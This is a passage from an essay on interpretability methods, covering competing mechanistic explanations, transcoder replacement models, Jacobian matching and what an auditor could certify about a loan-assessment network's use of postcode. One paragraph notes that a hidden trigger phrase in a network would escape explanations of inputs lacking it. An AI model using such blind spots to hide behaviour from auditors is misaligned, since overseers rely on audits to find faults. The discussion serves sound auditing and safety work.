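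Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each candidate place by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the network's activations, and comparing the two outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place. These explanations compete with one another because the researchers had deliberately fixed what they wanted to explain and how they would simplify it.

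One response they discuss is to give up on uniqueness and require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Others are to adopt stricter criteria or to require that an explanation pass several kinds of test. Zhang's group could adopt the first response, since interactions predict the outputs on masked inputs.

With large language models, the problem is closer to the one with interactions, because researchers often trace circuits in a replacement model, a copy in which transcoders replace layers that are hard to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that replacements are usually judged by whether their outputs match the original's, which is a behavioural criterion. By that standard, two mechanisms that always give the same outputs in tests are equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the replacement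 correspond to nothing in the original.

A replacement can agree with a model on every token and still have different circuits, just as B has a different hidden unit from A. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with it on 98.7% of tokens, and concludes that the quality of the replacement cannot explain why one type of circuit was missing from that model. This conclusion is too strong, because the agreement only makes a crude failure of the replacement unlikely.

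Anthropic has studied how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs through a different mechanism. Sawant and Krejčí describe a warning about this from Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, which a toy model illustrated in 2025. Suppose a layer doubles its input, and the input is 1 in every training example. A transcoder could learn a unit that always outputs 2. It would match the layer on every training example, but for an input of 1.5 it would output 2 instead of 3.

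The proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, also compares how quickly the outputs change as the inputs change. It would detect this mistake, because the doubling layer has a slope of 2 and the constant unit has a slope of 0. But it would not distinguish A from B. Their outputs agree everywhere, so their slopes also agree, except along the line x1 + x2 = 1, where neither network has a well-defined slope.

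Still, circuit researchers can test their claims inside the original network, which is an important advantage. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) studies a small model that judges whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. The researchers replaced a component of the model with their interpretation of it and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed on about 1.3% of samples when the interpretation used decision trees and on about 0.3% when it used only OR rules.

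The test could have failed, since leaving out a step that amplifies the interpretation's result before passing it on changed about 25% and 13.5% of the predictions. But two different interpretations of the same component both did well, so a low error rate doesn't show that either is the only correct one.

### What an auditor could certify

Suppose an auditor has to check whether a network that assesses loan applications uses the applicant's postcode. Each application has ten fields.

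With the full list of interactions for one application, the auditor could certify that the postcode has no effect on the network's output in any masked version of that application. This is true exactly when every AND interaction that includes the postcode is zero. The finding would cover 512 comparisons, one for each choice of which of the other nine fields to mask, and would need no assumptions about how the network works. But it would hold only for this applicant and one way of masking the postcode, so it would not rule out a different decision if the applicant moved to another town.

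A large interaction would also help an auditor decide what to test. Ren and colleagues found that a network trained to judge grammar gave the words "she was" an interaction of −4.28, although the phrase is correct, and they took this to be a flaw the network had learned. An auditor could write new sentences with and without "she was" and compare the network's judgments. If the network rejected correct sentences because of the phrase, the auditor would have proof of a fault without knowing its mechanism.

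Interactions can't reveal a trigger that the explained inputs don't contain. If the network approves any application with a certain phrase in its comments field, a thousand explanations of applications without the phrase may look normal. The interactions for an application that contains the phrase would probably make the effect of the comments field obvious.

Probes could show that a given layer contains information about the postcode. That would be a reason to investigate further, but not evidence that the decision depends on that information.

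HarsanyiNet could support a much stronger certificate. If no unit that contributes to the output has the postcode in its receptive field, the postcode cannot affect the decision for any applicant. The auditor could check this by inspecting only the connections, without running any applications. This works only if the lender uses a HarsanyiNet and training has left the postcode out of the receptive fields of all contributing units.

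For an ordinary network, a circuit analysis could show that certain units carry information about the postcode, and that disabling them changes the decisions on a stated set of test applications. A lender could use this result to remove the effect or monitor it. The auditor should then repeat the behavioural tests on the altered network, because disabling one circuit might leave another that still uses the postcode. In the XOR experiment, several circuits could each perform the whole computation.
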